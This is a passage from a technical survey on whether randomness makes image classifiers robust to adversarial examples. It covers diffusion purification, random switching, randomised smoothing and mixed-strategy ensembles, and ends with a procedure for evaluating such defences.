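A simple model shows why such directions exist. Suppose images follow a Gaussian distribution and each denoising step moves an image towards more likely ones. Along a direction in which images have variance s², a step of size h multiplies a perturbation by 1 − h/s². With h = 0.001, this factor is 0.9 for a variance of 0.01 and 0.999 for a variance of 1. After 22 steps, about 10% of the perturbation remains where the variance is 0.01 and 98% where it is 1. The purifier therefore removes changes that make an image unnatural but mostly keeps those that resemble ordinary variation between images.

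### Why averaging gradients helps only a little

A perturbation that fools the purifier under one draw of the noise tends to fail under another. Yuezhang and Wei attacked the defence under two different fixed draws and found an average correlation of 0.08 between the resulting perturbations. An EOT attack with 15 draws per step produced perturbations with a correlation of 0.17 to those for a fixed draw. By the cosine formula for linear classifiers given earlier, such a perturbation moves only 17% as far in the best direction for a particular draw as one of the same length pointing in that direction.

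More draws would probably raise this figure, but only up to a limit. Suppose the best perturbations for different draws share one common component and are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between any two is then the square of the correlation between each one and the common component. If two perturbations have a correlation of 0.08, even a perfect average would correlate with each one at only √0.08, or about 0.28. The short attack steps may have lowered the measured correlations, so the true limit could be higher. Liu and colleagues also found that more draws brought the attack's direction closer to the best one for known noise and reduced robust accuracy, with diminishing returns.

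Yuezhang and Wei conclude that EOT is a transfer attack, since the attacker optimises against one set of draws and the defender predicts with another. They also report that the remainder shrinks steadily as the correlation rises. Every attack they ran without knowledge of the noise had a correlation below 0.2. They covered the range from 0.2 to 1 by mixing the fixed-noise perturbation with random directions in varying proportions. An attacker needs to know the noise to construct these mixtures, so the test does not show that an ordinary EOT attack could reach such correlations.

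### The experiment with one, two and three seeds

Lucas and colleagues also removed the randomness from DiffPure, but got a very different result. They reset the random seed before each prediction so that the defence reused the same noise, then attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD. To test intermediate cases, they made the defence cycle through a few seeds.

| Seeds in the cycle | Robust accuracy |
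|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% |
| Unlimited (original defence) | 88% |

The defence kept 76% of its measured robustness with one seed, so Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection comes from deterministic denoising. In the experiments with known noise described above, Yuezhang and Wei measured a corresponding share of 40%, and Liu and colleagues measured 36%.

The difference probably comes from the attack. DiffPure's accuracy on clean images is about 90%, so an attack that leaves it at 88% has barely worked. Lucas and colleagues used each defence's published code, which for DiffPure probably meant the inaccurate adjoint gradients. A weak attack raises all the accuracy figures, but it raises the one-seed figure most, because good gradients would lower that figure most. This makes the deterministic part of the defence look larger than it is.

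The result for three seeds also suggests that the attack is weak. An attacker who faces only three noise patterns can compute the gradient for each and average them with no sampling error. If robust accuracy is still the same as with unlimited noise, the attack has probably failed to use this advantage.

Lucas and colleagues also describe the initial noise as the only random part of DiffPure, whereas the other two teams describe fresh noise during denoising as well. If resetting the seed did not fix that later noise, the one-seed defence was still partly random. Either way, Lucas and colleagues found, as the other teams did, that removing randomness lowers measured robustness, but their results differ from the others on how much robustness remains.

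### Does the fixed-noise figure measure robustness?

Fixing the noise is a good way to test what purification does on its own, because it removes the sampling error and lets the attacker optimise against exactly the function that the defender will evaluate. But a real attacker may not know the noise. Liu and colleagues note that the setting is realistic if the attacker knows the seed or the initial state of the random number generator. If the defender draws the noise secretly after receiving the image, the attacker needs one perturbation that works for many draws, unless they can submit the same image repeatedly until they get a favourable draw.

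The remainder in Yuezhang and Wei's split may therefore have two causes. Some of it reflects poor optimisation, as the lower figures for longer attacks show, and a better attack could remove that part. The rest may arise because few or no perturbations fool the classifier on most noise draws. Calling the whole remainder gradient masking assumes that such perturbations exist and that the attacks have failed to find them. The fixed-noise tests show only that, for most images, each draw has its own successful perturbations.

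Liu and colleagues argue instead that randomness provides real protection. They gave the attacker 128 possible noise patterns, averaged the gradients over all of them, and compared this attack with one on a single known pattern. As they increased the perturbation size, the loss rose sharply for the single pattern but only moderately for the 128. They conclude that no direction is effective against all the noise at once.

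The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. Each perturbation came from a single sign step, and the test measured the loss only along that direction. As with ordinary networks, the gradient may change direction as the perturbation grows, and an attack with many steps could find a common weakness that a single step misses. A stronger test would run a long PGD attack on all 128 patterns and count how many the final perturbation fools.

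## Does randomness make a classifier robust or only harder to attack?

The doubt about diffusion-based purification applies to every randomised classifier. Randomness has made the classifier robust if no perturbation within the budget fools it on most draws of θ. If such perturbations exist but noisy gradients make them hard to find, randomness has only made the classifier harder to attack, and a better optimiser or more computation will find them.

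### The defenders' case

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) based their case for randomness in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* on two experiments. In the first, moving images in random directions barely changed a network's outputs, so an attacker has to find unusual directions. In the second, they trained several networks with the same architecture from different starting weights, and the same attack found adversarial examples in a different place for each network. They concluded that an attacker facing a random choice among such networks has to find a weakness common to all of them, and that this is strictly harder than fooling one.

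"All" overstates the task, since a perturbation that fools 60% of draws is already a serious problem for the defender. But a sound inequality lies behind the argument:

max_δ E_θ[error] ≤ E_θ[max_δ error].

The attacker chooses δ after seeing θ on the right-hand side of the inequality, but must choose one δ for all θ on the left. A randomised classifier's worst-case error is therefore never higher than the average worst-case error of the classifiers it draws from, though it can be higher than the worst-case error of the best one. If every classifier it draws has its own adversarial perturbation, the right-hand side is 100% and the inequality gives no useful bound.

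Defenders also argue that randomness makes the attacker's search harder. In *Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the same team made gradient variance a design goal, arguing that a good randomisation strategy spreads the input gradients widely. If the gradients pointed in every direction equally often, following them would be no better than a random walk.

Hierarchical random switching puts this into practice by splitting a network into blocks, training several parallel channels with different weights for each block, and picking one channel per block at random for every prediction. Two blocks of 30 channels give 900 possible paths. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.7%, compared with 79.2% for the ordinary network. The next table compares the standard deviation of the input gradient with the defence rate, which is the share of targeted PGD attacks that failed, averaged over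 several budgets.

| Defence | Gradient deviation | Defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.11 | 29.6% |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 0.23 | 29.6% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| Switching, 10 × 10 channels | 0.74 | 61.0% |
| Switching, 20 × 20 channels | 0.79 | 66.7% |
| Switching, 30 × 30 channels | 0.80 | 69.7% |

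At ε = 8/255, PGD succeeded on 51.1% of images against switching and on 100% against the other randomised defences. Adversarial training that gave the same protection as switching lost about seven more percentage points of clean accuracy.

### Does gradient variance show robustness?

The deviation and the defence rate rise together, but not in proportion. The deviation grows by 0.52 between no defence and the strongest dropout, but the defence rate grows by only 3.4 percentage points. Moving from Gaussian noise to the smallest switching network raises the defence rate by 21 points, although the deviation grows by only 0.10. Noise and dropout disturb a single network, whereas switching selects among separately trained channels, which may have different weaknesses. Those differences would produce both more varied gradients and more failed attacks, in which case the gradient variance would not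 be the cause of the protection.

Randomness can also add gradient variance without making a classifier more robust. Random logit scaling, for example, changes no labels, so the same perturbations succeed, but the defender can use it to make the length of the margin loss gradient vary as much as they like. A deterministic network can be robust with no gradient variance.

The attack in these tests was also poorly suited to a random target. Wang and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps of size 0.1. If pixel values span a range of 1, the last gradient alone determines the final perturbation at ε = 8/255, as in the attack on random resizing described earlier. With a deterministic network, that gradient is at least computed from the function the defender will evaluate, but with the largest switching network it is computed from only one of 900 possible paths.

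Wang and colleagues also tried EOT with ten draws per step, which raised success rates only slightly, and saw no significant gain from more draws. But with steps this long, the final perturbation still reflected just ten paths. In another test, attacking one fixed path worked less well than attacking the changing network, which they took as a sign that the protection did not come from misleading gradients. This result does show that perturbations for one path transfer poorly to others, but a different perturbation might still fool most paths. The smallest switching network has only 100 paths, so an attacker could take shorter steps and average the gradients of all the paths at every step, with no sampling noise. That attack would separate the two explanations much better.

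Changing the number of paths does not separate them. In a test with five channels per block, a PGD attack on the margin loss succeeded on 85.5% of images with one block, 81.2% with two and 65.9% with three. More paths make the gradients noisier, but they also make a common weakness less likely. (With three blocks, clean accuracy fell to 74.9%.)

Wang and colleagues compared defences by dividing the gain in defence rate by the loss of clean accuracy. Under PGD, switching scored 35.4 on this measure and adversarial training scored 7.4. A weak attack inflates the gain, and when a defence loses almost no clean accuracy, dividing by that small loss magnifies any error in the evaluation.

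### Robustness at the expense of accuracy

A randomised classifier can also look more robust because it has become less accurate. Gao and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example, although they draw a different lesson from it. Two equally common classes have labels y = −1 and y = +1, and inputs from class y follow a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The best classifier without a defence predicts the sign of x and is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%. If an attacker can move x by up to ε = 1, the classifier stays right only when x started more than 1 from the boundary on the correct side, which has probability Φ(0) = 50%.

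The defender now adds noise θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and predicts the sign of x + θ. The sum has variance 2 and a mean of 0 for the negative class and 2 for the positive class. Clean accuracy is therefore

½[Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] = ½(0.500 + 0.921) = 71.1%.

Under attack, the share of inputs that stay correct is

½[Φ(−1/√2) + Φ(1/√2)] = ½(0.240 + 0.760) = 50%.

The noise has shifted the data, so a defender would retrain the classifier on noisy inputs. The best boundary moves to 1, and the classifier predicts the sign of x + θ − 1. Clean accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, and the share that survives the attack is again 50%. Taking a majority vote over many draws averages out the noise and recovers the original classifier.

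The table gives robust accuracy among initially correct inputs, as Gao and colleagues measure it, and among all inputs. It also shows how often the defended classifier agrees with the original one.

| Classifier | Agreement with original | Clean accuracy | Robust, among correct inputs | Robust, among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Randomised | 75.0% | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
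| Randomised and retrained | 81.8% | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| With majority vote | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

(Gao and colleagues once print 67.7% instead of 70.4% in their appendix, but the formula gives 70.4%.)

Randomisation raises measured robustness by 11 percentage points, but the share of inputs that survive the attack stays at 50%. The measure rises because it divides that share by the accuracy without an attack, which falls. A classifier that always answers +1 would score 100% on this measure, because the attacker can never change a correct answer.

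### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

From this example Gao and colleagues derived a general trade-off. They call a classifier invariant to a defence if the defence's random transformation does not change its predictions. A perfectly invariant classifier gives the same answers with or without the defence, so the defence cannot help. For the cases in between, they proved that the defended classifier's robustness strictly decreases as it becomes more invariant to recover its accuracy.

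The theorem rests on narrow assumptions. The classifier predicts the sign of x + θ − k and can gain invariance only by moving its boundary k towards 1. Majority voting comes afterwards, with enough votes to remove the randomness, and the proof fixes the noise variance and ε at 1. Under these assumptions the share of all inputs that survive the attack is

½[Φ((k − 1)/√2) + Φ((1 − k)/√2)] = 50%

for every k, because the two terms always add up to 1. The robustness in the theorem is therefore 50% divided by clean accuracy, and it falls only because clean accuracy rises.

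With other budgets, the share of all inputs that survive does change.

| Budget ε | Original | Randomised | Randomised and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 39.1% | 36.2% |

At ε = 0.5 the noise makes the classifier less robust, and retraining recovers part of the loss. But the order is reversed on Gao and colleagues' measure, with 85.7% for the randomised classifier, 83.9% after retraining and 82.2% for the original. At ε = 1.5 the noise makes the classifier more robust, although a classifier that always answers +1 scores 50%, higher than all three.

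The example also leaves out the variation in weaknesses between draws of θ that defenders count on. In one dimension, the best attack moves x towards the other class whatever θ is, so every draw has the same weakness. The example is therefore not evidence against a defence whose draws have different weaknesses.

Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images and attacked the network before and after fine-tuning it on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The fall in robustness cannot be due only to a change in the success rate's denominator, because almost no images survived the attack after fine-tuning.

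Gao and colleagues repeated the test with Gaussian noise and a majority vote over 500 draws. Targeted attacks were nearly impossible at noise levels of 0.3 and above before fine-tuning, but succeeded far more often afterwards. A network that has never seen such noise makes many errors even without an attack, so an attacker has trouble steering it to a chosen label. They conclude that these defences owe their apparent robustness to the errors they introduce. They suggest that future defences should either limit the variation to adversarial inputs or make each random draw solve a separate part of the task, so that one perturbation cannot defeat all the draws.

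### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing uses noise to define a new, averaged classifier. Let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value (here σ does not refer to gradient noise), and let p be the probability that the network labels x + η correctly. The smoothed classifier outputs the most probable label. With two classes and p above one half, it stays correct for every perturbation with

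‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This radius is the certificate.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced p. On some region of noisy images the network is right, and that region has probability p when the noise is centred on x. The perturbation moves the centre to x + δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, the region that loses the most probability is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and the shift brings the centre closer to it by ‖δ‖₂. The probability of a correct label falls to

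Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below the radius. Any other region keeps at least as much probability, so the result holds for every network.

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. Doubling σ doubles the radius if p stays the same, but more noise usually lowers p. Gao and colleagues tested two smoothed ImageNet networks, which had accuracies of 67% at σ = 0.25 and 57% at σ = 0.5.

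Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates a lower bound from samples. If the network is right on all 1,000 samples, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.23. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender can reduce by drawing more samples.

The proof covers every δ within the radius and does not depend on gradients, so no optimiser can find an adversarial example there. Slow convergence does not guarantee this, because an attack that needs a million gradients will still succeed once someone has enough compute to calculate them.

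The certificate covers only ℓ2 perturbations within these radii. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 12.2, far beyond the radii covered. Gao and colleagues' successful ℓ∞ attacks on smoothed classifiers therefore do not contradict the proof.

The proof also assumes that the noise does not depend on δ. An attacker who knew the defender's draws in advance could look for a perturbation that works against those particular draws. With enough draws, though, the defender does not need to keep them secret. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a majority vote over t draws fixed in advance has, with high probability, an adversarial loss close to that of the randomised classifier. The number of draws has to grow with log |A|, where A is the adversary's set of options.

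The logarithm comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that under each allowed perturbation a single draw is right with probability at least 0.75. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a vote over t draws fails for one given perturbation is at most exp(−t/8). The chance that it fails for at least one of them is at most |A| exp(−t/8), which is small once t is well above 8 log |A|. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 levels, log |A| is about 8,700, so somewhat more than 70,000 fixed draws are enough. The tests of diffusion-based purification used a single fixed draw, which is far too few for this argument to apply.

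Smoothing protects a classifier by averaging, which makes the prediction change slowly as the input moves. A deterministic classifier can reproduce this effect, so the protection doesn't depend on unpredictability.

### Mixing classifiers with different weaknesses

Randomness can make a classifier more robust if no single perturbation fools every network the defender might use. Suppose one perturbation fools network A and another fools network B, but none fools both. An attacker who knows which network the defender uses always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the network after receiving the image, each perturbation succeeds only half the time. The worst expected error falls from 1 to ½, however much computation the attacker has. In game theory, this random choice is a mixed strategy.

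*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example. Half of the inputs have label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have label +1 and lie at −1 or +1 with equal probability. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ predicts +1 to the left of −½, and f₂ predicts +1 to the right of ½. The table gives each group's highest probability of error.

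| Inputs | Share | f₁ | f₂ | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label −1, at 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Label +1, at −1 | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label +1, at +1 | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total error | | 1 | 1 | ¾ |

The attacker fools f₁ by moving an input from 0 to −1, and fools f₂ by moving it to +1. No move fools both, so the coin toss halves this group's error. It doesn't reduce the error for the other two groups, because the attacker can move all of their inputs to 0, where both classifiers output −1.

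The example shows that mixing f₁ and f₂ is better than using either alone, but not that the best defence is random. A classifier that always predicts −1 has an error of only ½. No classifier can do better, since the attacker can move every +1 input to 0 and make the classes identical.

Voting can also beat random choice. If no perturbation fools more than one of three networks, a majority vote is always right, while a random choice is wrong up to a third of the time. If some perturbation fools two of the three, the vote is wrong, while a random choice is wrong two thirds of the time.

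Averaging the networks' outputs is riskier than picking a network at random. Suppose that, under attack, one network is confidently wrong on half the images and narrowly right on the rest, while a second network does the reverse. Each network has an error of 50%, but their average is wrong on every image because the confident mistake outweighs the narrowly correct answer. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* proves that a randomised ensemble never has a higher adversarial risk than its worst member, and gives an example with two linear classifiers in which the deterministic average has a higher risk than either.

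Meunier and colleagues also proved that the lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. This holds if both sides may randomise and the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. The defender then loses nothing by revealing the probabilities of the mixture, provided the draw stays secret. The best randomised classifier is at least as robust as the best deterministic one, but the theorem does not show that it is strictly better. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart, and that the exact conditions under which randomness is necessary remain unknown.

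### What a penalty on attacks changes

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that for any deterministic classifier h₁, they can construct a mixture of classifiers that does strictly better in the worst case. However, their game penalises the attacker. In one version, the attacker loses λ for each altered input and gains 1 for each misclassification.

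Such an attacker alters only inputs within ε of the boundary, because altering the others would incur the penalty λ without any gain. The defender's best response, h₂, reverses the labels in that strip. The attacker would then want to change the attack, and the defender would want to change the classifier in turn, so no pair of deterministic strategies is stable. Pinot and colleagues therefore use h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise, where α exceeds both λ and 1 − λ.

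For λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, an attack on an input in the strip yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 without the mixture and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 with it, because it then fools only h₁. The mixture also makes inputs between ε and 2ε from the boundary vulnerable, since the attacker can move them into the strip, where h₂ is wrong. But this succeeds only 10% of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to do it.

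The argument fails if there is no penalty for attacking. The attacker will then also attack inputs in the outer band, so mixing raises the error there from 0 to 0.1 while lowering the error in the strip from 1 to 0.9. Mixing then helps only if the strip contains more inputs than the band. In the two-class example of Gao and colleagues with ε = 0.5, the strip contains 15% of inputs and the band contains 19%, so mixing makes the classifier less robust. The standard threat model has no penalty within the budget, so the theorem does not apply to it.

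### Randomised ensembles in practice

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture for CIFAR-10. They trained one network adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples against the first. The defender uses the first with probability 0.8. Against PGD on the exact expectation, the mixture had 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

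The 55% cannot be right if the first network is as robust as the single one. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first, which would then be right on 42% of images. Even if the second network were right on every image, the mixture's accuracy would be

0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%.

The attack on the whole mixture therefore did worse than an attack on one part of it. The expectation was exact, so sampling noise did not cause the difference.

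Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked the networks one at a time and showed that an ensemble of this design was less robust than a single adversarially trained network. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with five network architectures and both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The second network in these mixtures was not trained against attacks on itself, so it is probably easy to fool, and adding it can reduce robustness more than the random choice between networks increases it.

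In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Meunier and colleagues trained every network in the mixture against attacks on the whole mixture. Robust accuracy was just over one percentage point higher than with ordinary adversarial training, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four. The attack followed gradients of the mixture for 100 steps with five restarts, so it may have missed the kind of perturbation that Dbouk and Shanbhag found, and even a small number of misses could account for the one-point gain.

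### When cost alone is enough

A defence that only makes attacks harder can still be worthwhile if the attacker lacks the means to overcome it. Gao and colleagues accept that random pre-processing hinders an attacker who has few queries or doesn't know the transformations. Such an attacker cannot average out the noise and may never find a perturbation that works consistently. But an attacker who works out the transformations from the model's outputs can simulate them and compute the average without further queries, unless the defender keeps changing them.

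Time can also limit an attacker. In the experiment described earlier, attacking diffusion-based purification on ImageNet took about 1.3 hours of GPU time per image. That is practical for someone preparing one picture to upload, but too slow for a live video stream in which each frame needs a new perturbation within milliseconds. Attackers who can prepare in advance can avoid this limit, as the team behind the 3D-printed turtle did.

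The number of attempts also matters. If a perturbation succeeds on half of the draws, an attacker who can submit it five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The coin toss halves the error only if the attacker has a single attempt or faces serious consequences for each failure. Pinot and colleagues' penalty λ represents a similar constraint on the attacker, so their theorem is most useful where altering an input has a real drawback for the attacker, such as the risk of detection.

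## How should a randomised defence be tested?

A randomised classifier may label the same perturbed image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, whereas a deterministic classifier always gives it the same label. A tester therefore has to decide what counts as a successful attack before choosing how to search for one.

### What counts as success?

Most papers measure expected error, the share of fresh draws of the defence's randomness on which the classifier mislabels the perturbed image. This measure is appropriate when the attacker gets a single attempt. Someone uploading a banned picture may be able to try again after each rejection, and then one error in N tries is enough. If the defender takes a majority vote over many draws, only errors of the vote matter.

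If each prediction is correct with probability p and the predictions are independent, all N are correct with probability p^N. The table compares this with the probability that a majority vote is correct in a two-class problem.

| One draw correct (p) | All 10 tries correct | All 100 tries correct | Vote over 101 draws correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
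| 60% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 98% |
| 40% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 2% |

Voting helps against a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one. At p = 60%, the vote is wrong about 2% of the time, so it has only about a 12% chance of being right 100 times in a row.

Two randomised defences with the same average robust accuracy can differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated tries. Suppose the average is 60%. If the classifier is always right on 60% of the images and always wrong on the rest, ten tries change nothing, but if it is right 60% of the time on every image, ten tries reduce robust accuracy to 0.6%. A tester therefore needs to estimate the error rate for each image, which takes many random draws. An image that is classified correctly 99% of the time has a 90% chance of being classified correctly in all of ten scoring runs, so ten runs will usually miss its errors.

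When the draws are independent, the perturbation with the lowest probability p of a correct prediction is also the best one under the at-least-one-error criterion, for any number of tries N. Sitawarin and colleagues mention this criterion as perhaps more realistic in some settings and expect the best attack for it to be very different from EOT, but the main difference is that the attacker can stop optimising much sooner. An error rate of 5% per prediction already gives a 99.4% chance of at least one error in 100 tries.

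### Repeated tries and fixed seeds

Lucas and colleagues used repeated tries to argue against randomness altogether. They compared randomised smoothing with a fixed-seed version that reuses the same noise for every prediction, as in their test of DiffPure. If the defender picks the seed at random once, the two versions have the same expected accuracy on a single try. On later tries, the fixed-seed version gives the same answer again, while the randomised one may get it wrong even if it was right before.

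To measure the effect, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. The randomised version was less robust at every size, including the 100 copies per vote used in the original work on smoothing. The images contained no adversarial perturbation, so the experiment measured how often an ordinary image is misclassified if someone keeps resubmitting it.

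A fixed seed is an advantage only if the attacker does not exploit it. Suppose that for every noise pattern some perturbation fools the defence, but the best perturbation against random noise works on only 10% of draws. An attacker who knows the fixed seed succeeds on the first try. Against fresh noise, the same attacker succeeds on the first try 10% of the time and needs seven tries for a better than even chance. Results for diffusion-based purification with known noise suggest that such defences exist.

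Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against both the randomised and deterministic versions. With about five or more noisy copies per prediction, smoothing with a fixed seed was as robust as randomised smoothing. A defence based on an energy-based model also gave nearly identical results with and without randomness. They conclude that the protection comes from averaging or purification, which a deterministic defence can also do. But as with DiffPure, the attacks may have been too weak to reveal a difference between the two versions.

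Lucas and colleagues' argument is stronger as advice about testing. Randomness makes it harder to check whether gradients are useful, and it weakens the gradient-free attacks that testers use to expose gradient masking. They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also evaluate a deterministic version of it.

### A test procedure

The evidence on attacks so far suggests the following procedure.

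1. Fix the prediction rule and the success criterion. The rule is part of the defence, and changing it can change the results considerably. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put a diffusion purifier in front of a model that answers questions about photographs containing text. On clean photographs, purification cost 10.8 percentage points of accuracy when they averaged the scores of four draws, but only 4.0 when they took the most common answer from 20.

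2. Compute exact gradients wherever possible, because averaging does not remove bias. Gradient checkpointing often makes this affordable. If a step has no useful derivative, also test a version of the defence without it. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that new defences based on random transformations use only differentiable ones.

3. Attack an objective that matches the prediction rule, then try others. An objective that matches less well may be easier to optimise, as mean logits were against random transformations. The lowest robust accuracy is the one to report.

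4. Raise the number of steps and the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling, and retune the step size each time. Vary the steps and draws separately as well as together. If accuracy levels off, that only shows that this attack has stopped improving, so a different loss or optimiser may still lower it.

5. Score the final perturbations on fresh draws. Suppose an attacker makes ten restarts that each fool the classifier on half of all draws, tests each restart on 20 draws and keeps the best. By luck, the best will appear to succeed about 67% of the time. New draws bring the estimate back to 50%.

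6. Report an interval that covers the choice of images as well as the draws. At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin from sampling images is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 13 for 60. The much narrower intervals that Sitawarin and colleagues give leave this source of error out.

7. Repeat the attack with the randomness fixed to known values. An attacker who knows the draws should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If measured robust accuracy rises instead, the optimiser has failed for some reason other than unpredictable noise. A large fall shows how much secrecy protects against the current attack, though a better attack might remove that protection.

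8. Run gradient-free and transfer attacks as a check. If they find perturbations that the white-box attack missed, the white-box attack was too weak. Noise hinders gradient-free attacks too, so they are most informative on the fixed-randomness version.

Lucas and colleagues propose subspace grid-sweep, a simple gradient-free check for deterministic classifiers. The tester picks between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of images and classifies points on a regular grid within the budget. With six directions and nine positions along each, the grid has up to 531,441 points. The tester then runs PGD and a random search in the same subspace and compares which images each method can make the classifier misclassify.

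They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, the discontinuous activation defence described earlier, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table covers only the images on which at least one method fooled the model, and gives the share of them on which each method succeeded.

| Method | Ordinary network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random search | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one run | 92% | 63% |
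| PGD, 20 restarts | 100% | 91% |

PGD found every known weakness of the ordinary network but missed some in the defended one, which suggests the defence made that network's gradients less useful. The check can reveal such a failure but can't establish robustness, because six directions cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional space.

### Why AutoAttack can mislead

Researchers often use AutoAttack as a standard test, but it was designed for deterministic classifiers. Each of its attacks usually stops perturbing an image after the first misclassification, which is enough if the classifier always gives the same output for the same input. A randomised classifier may make that error on only one random draw, so the attacker would do better to continue until the perturbation works on most draws.

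AutoAttack also has a random mode, which uses two versions of PGD and averages 20 draws per step. On the Imagenette defence that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned, this mode reduced accuracy only from 89.0% to 88.6%. The standard mode, with ten draws per step, reduced it to 85.5%, while ordinary PGD with EOT reduced it to 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.1% under the standard mode and 33.8% under PGD with EOT.

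Early stopping cannot fully explain why AutoAttack was weaker than ordinary PGD with EOT. Sitawarin and colleagues also counted AutoAttack as successful on an image if the classifier got it wrong even once during the attack. By this generous count, 77.3% of Imagenette images still survived the standard mode and 83.8% survived the random mode. AutoAttack never stopped early on these images, yet they outnumber the images that remained correct under PGD with EOT.

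Noise probably also disrupts AutoAttack's choice of step size. At set checkpoints, AutoAttack's version of PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*). When noise dominates the measured loss, only about half of the steps appear to raise it, so the step size is halved at every checkpoint even if the attack is making progress. It would fall from 2ε to ε/8 after 70% of the steps. After each halving, the search returns to the best point so far, which may have been selected because noise raised its measured loss.

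Twenty draws per step may also be too few against strong noise, and an evaluator who uses a fixed number of draws cannot tell whether more would have lowered the accuracy further.

### Too few draws

*DRIFT* is an example of a defence whose main test used a small number of draws. It places four small trainable filters in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. The filters are trained to have gradients that point in different directions, so that averaging them gives an attacker little useful information. In the main test, with 40 steps and five draws per step at ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 56.7% for a vision transformer, a type of image classifier.

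A separate test on the same model varied the number of draws.

| Draws per step | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 38.6% | 18.5% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so 38.6% is an upper bound, and the main result is at least 18 percentage points too high. Increasing the draws from 10 to 20 still gained 6.3 points at ε = 8/255, although the paper describes the smaller gains at low budgets as partial saturation. The test also used 40 steps throughout.

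If the defender picks each of the four filters equally often, an attacker can compute the exact average gradient from four gradients, one per filter, instead of sampling. The main attack used five gradients per step, and five random draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time. Using the exact average would remove the sampling noise, and going through the filters one at a time, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did with randomised ensembles, might lower accuracy further.

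The designers also tested an attack that combined EOT with BPDA, using the identity as a stand-in for the filters. This raised the vision transformer's robust accuracy from 56.7% to 64.2%. Because the filters are differentiable, the stand-in replaced a correct gradient with an incorrect one, so the higher figure is not evidence that the defence withstands a stronger attacker.

*DRIFT* checks for gradient masking by comparing computed gradients with measured changes in the loss along random directions. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which the designers consider small. But the median gradient length was 1.67, so for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the slope along a random direction would typically be only about 0.004. The error is therefore at least as large as the slope being checked. The designers also tested perturbations made for one filter on the other three, but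 they do not report how each filter performs against perturbations made for itself, which would have tested the defence with its randomness fixed.

### When a transfer attack does better

Habibi and colleagues tested a network of coupled oscillators, units that start in random states and repeatedly adjust them to those of their neighbours. They trained it without adversarial examples and reported 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under AutoAttack's random mode with 20 draws. Robust accuracy was similar under PGD with five draws per step and five restarts, falling from 79.8% after ten steps to 76.1% after 100.

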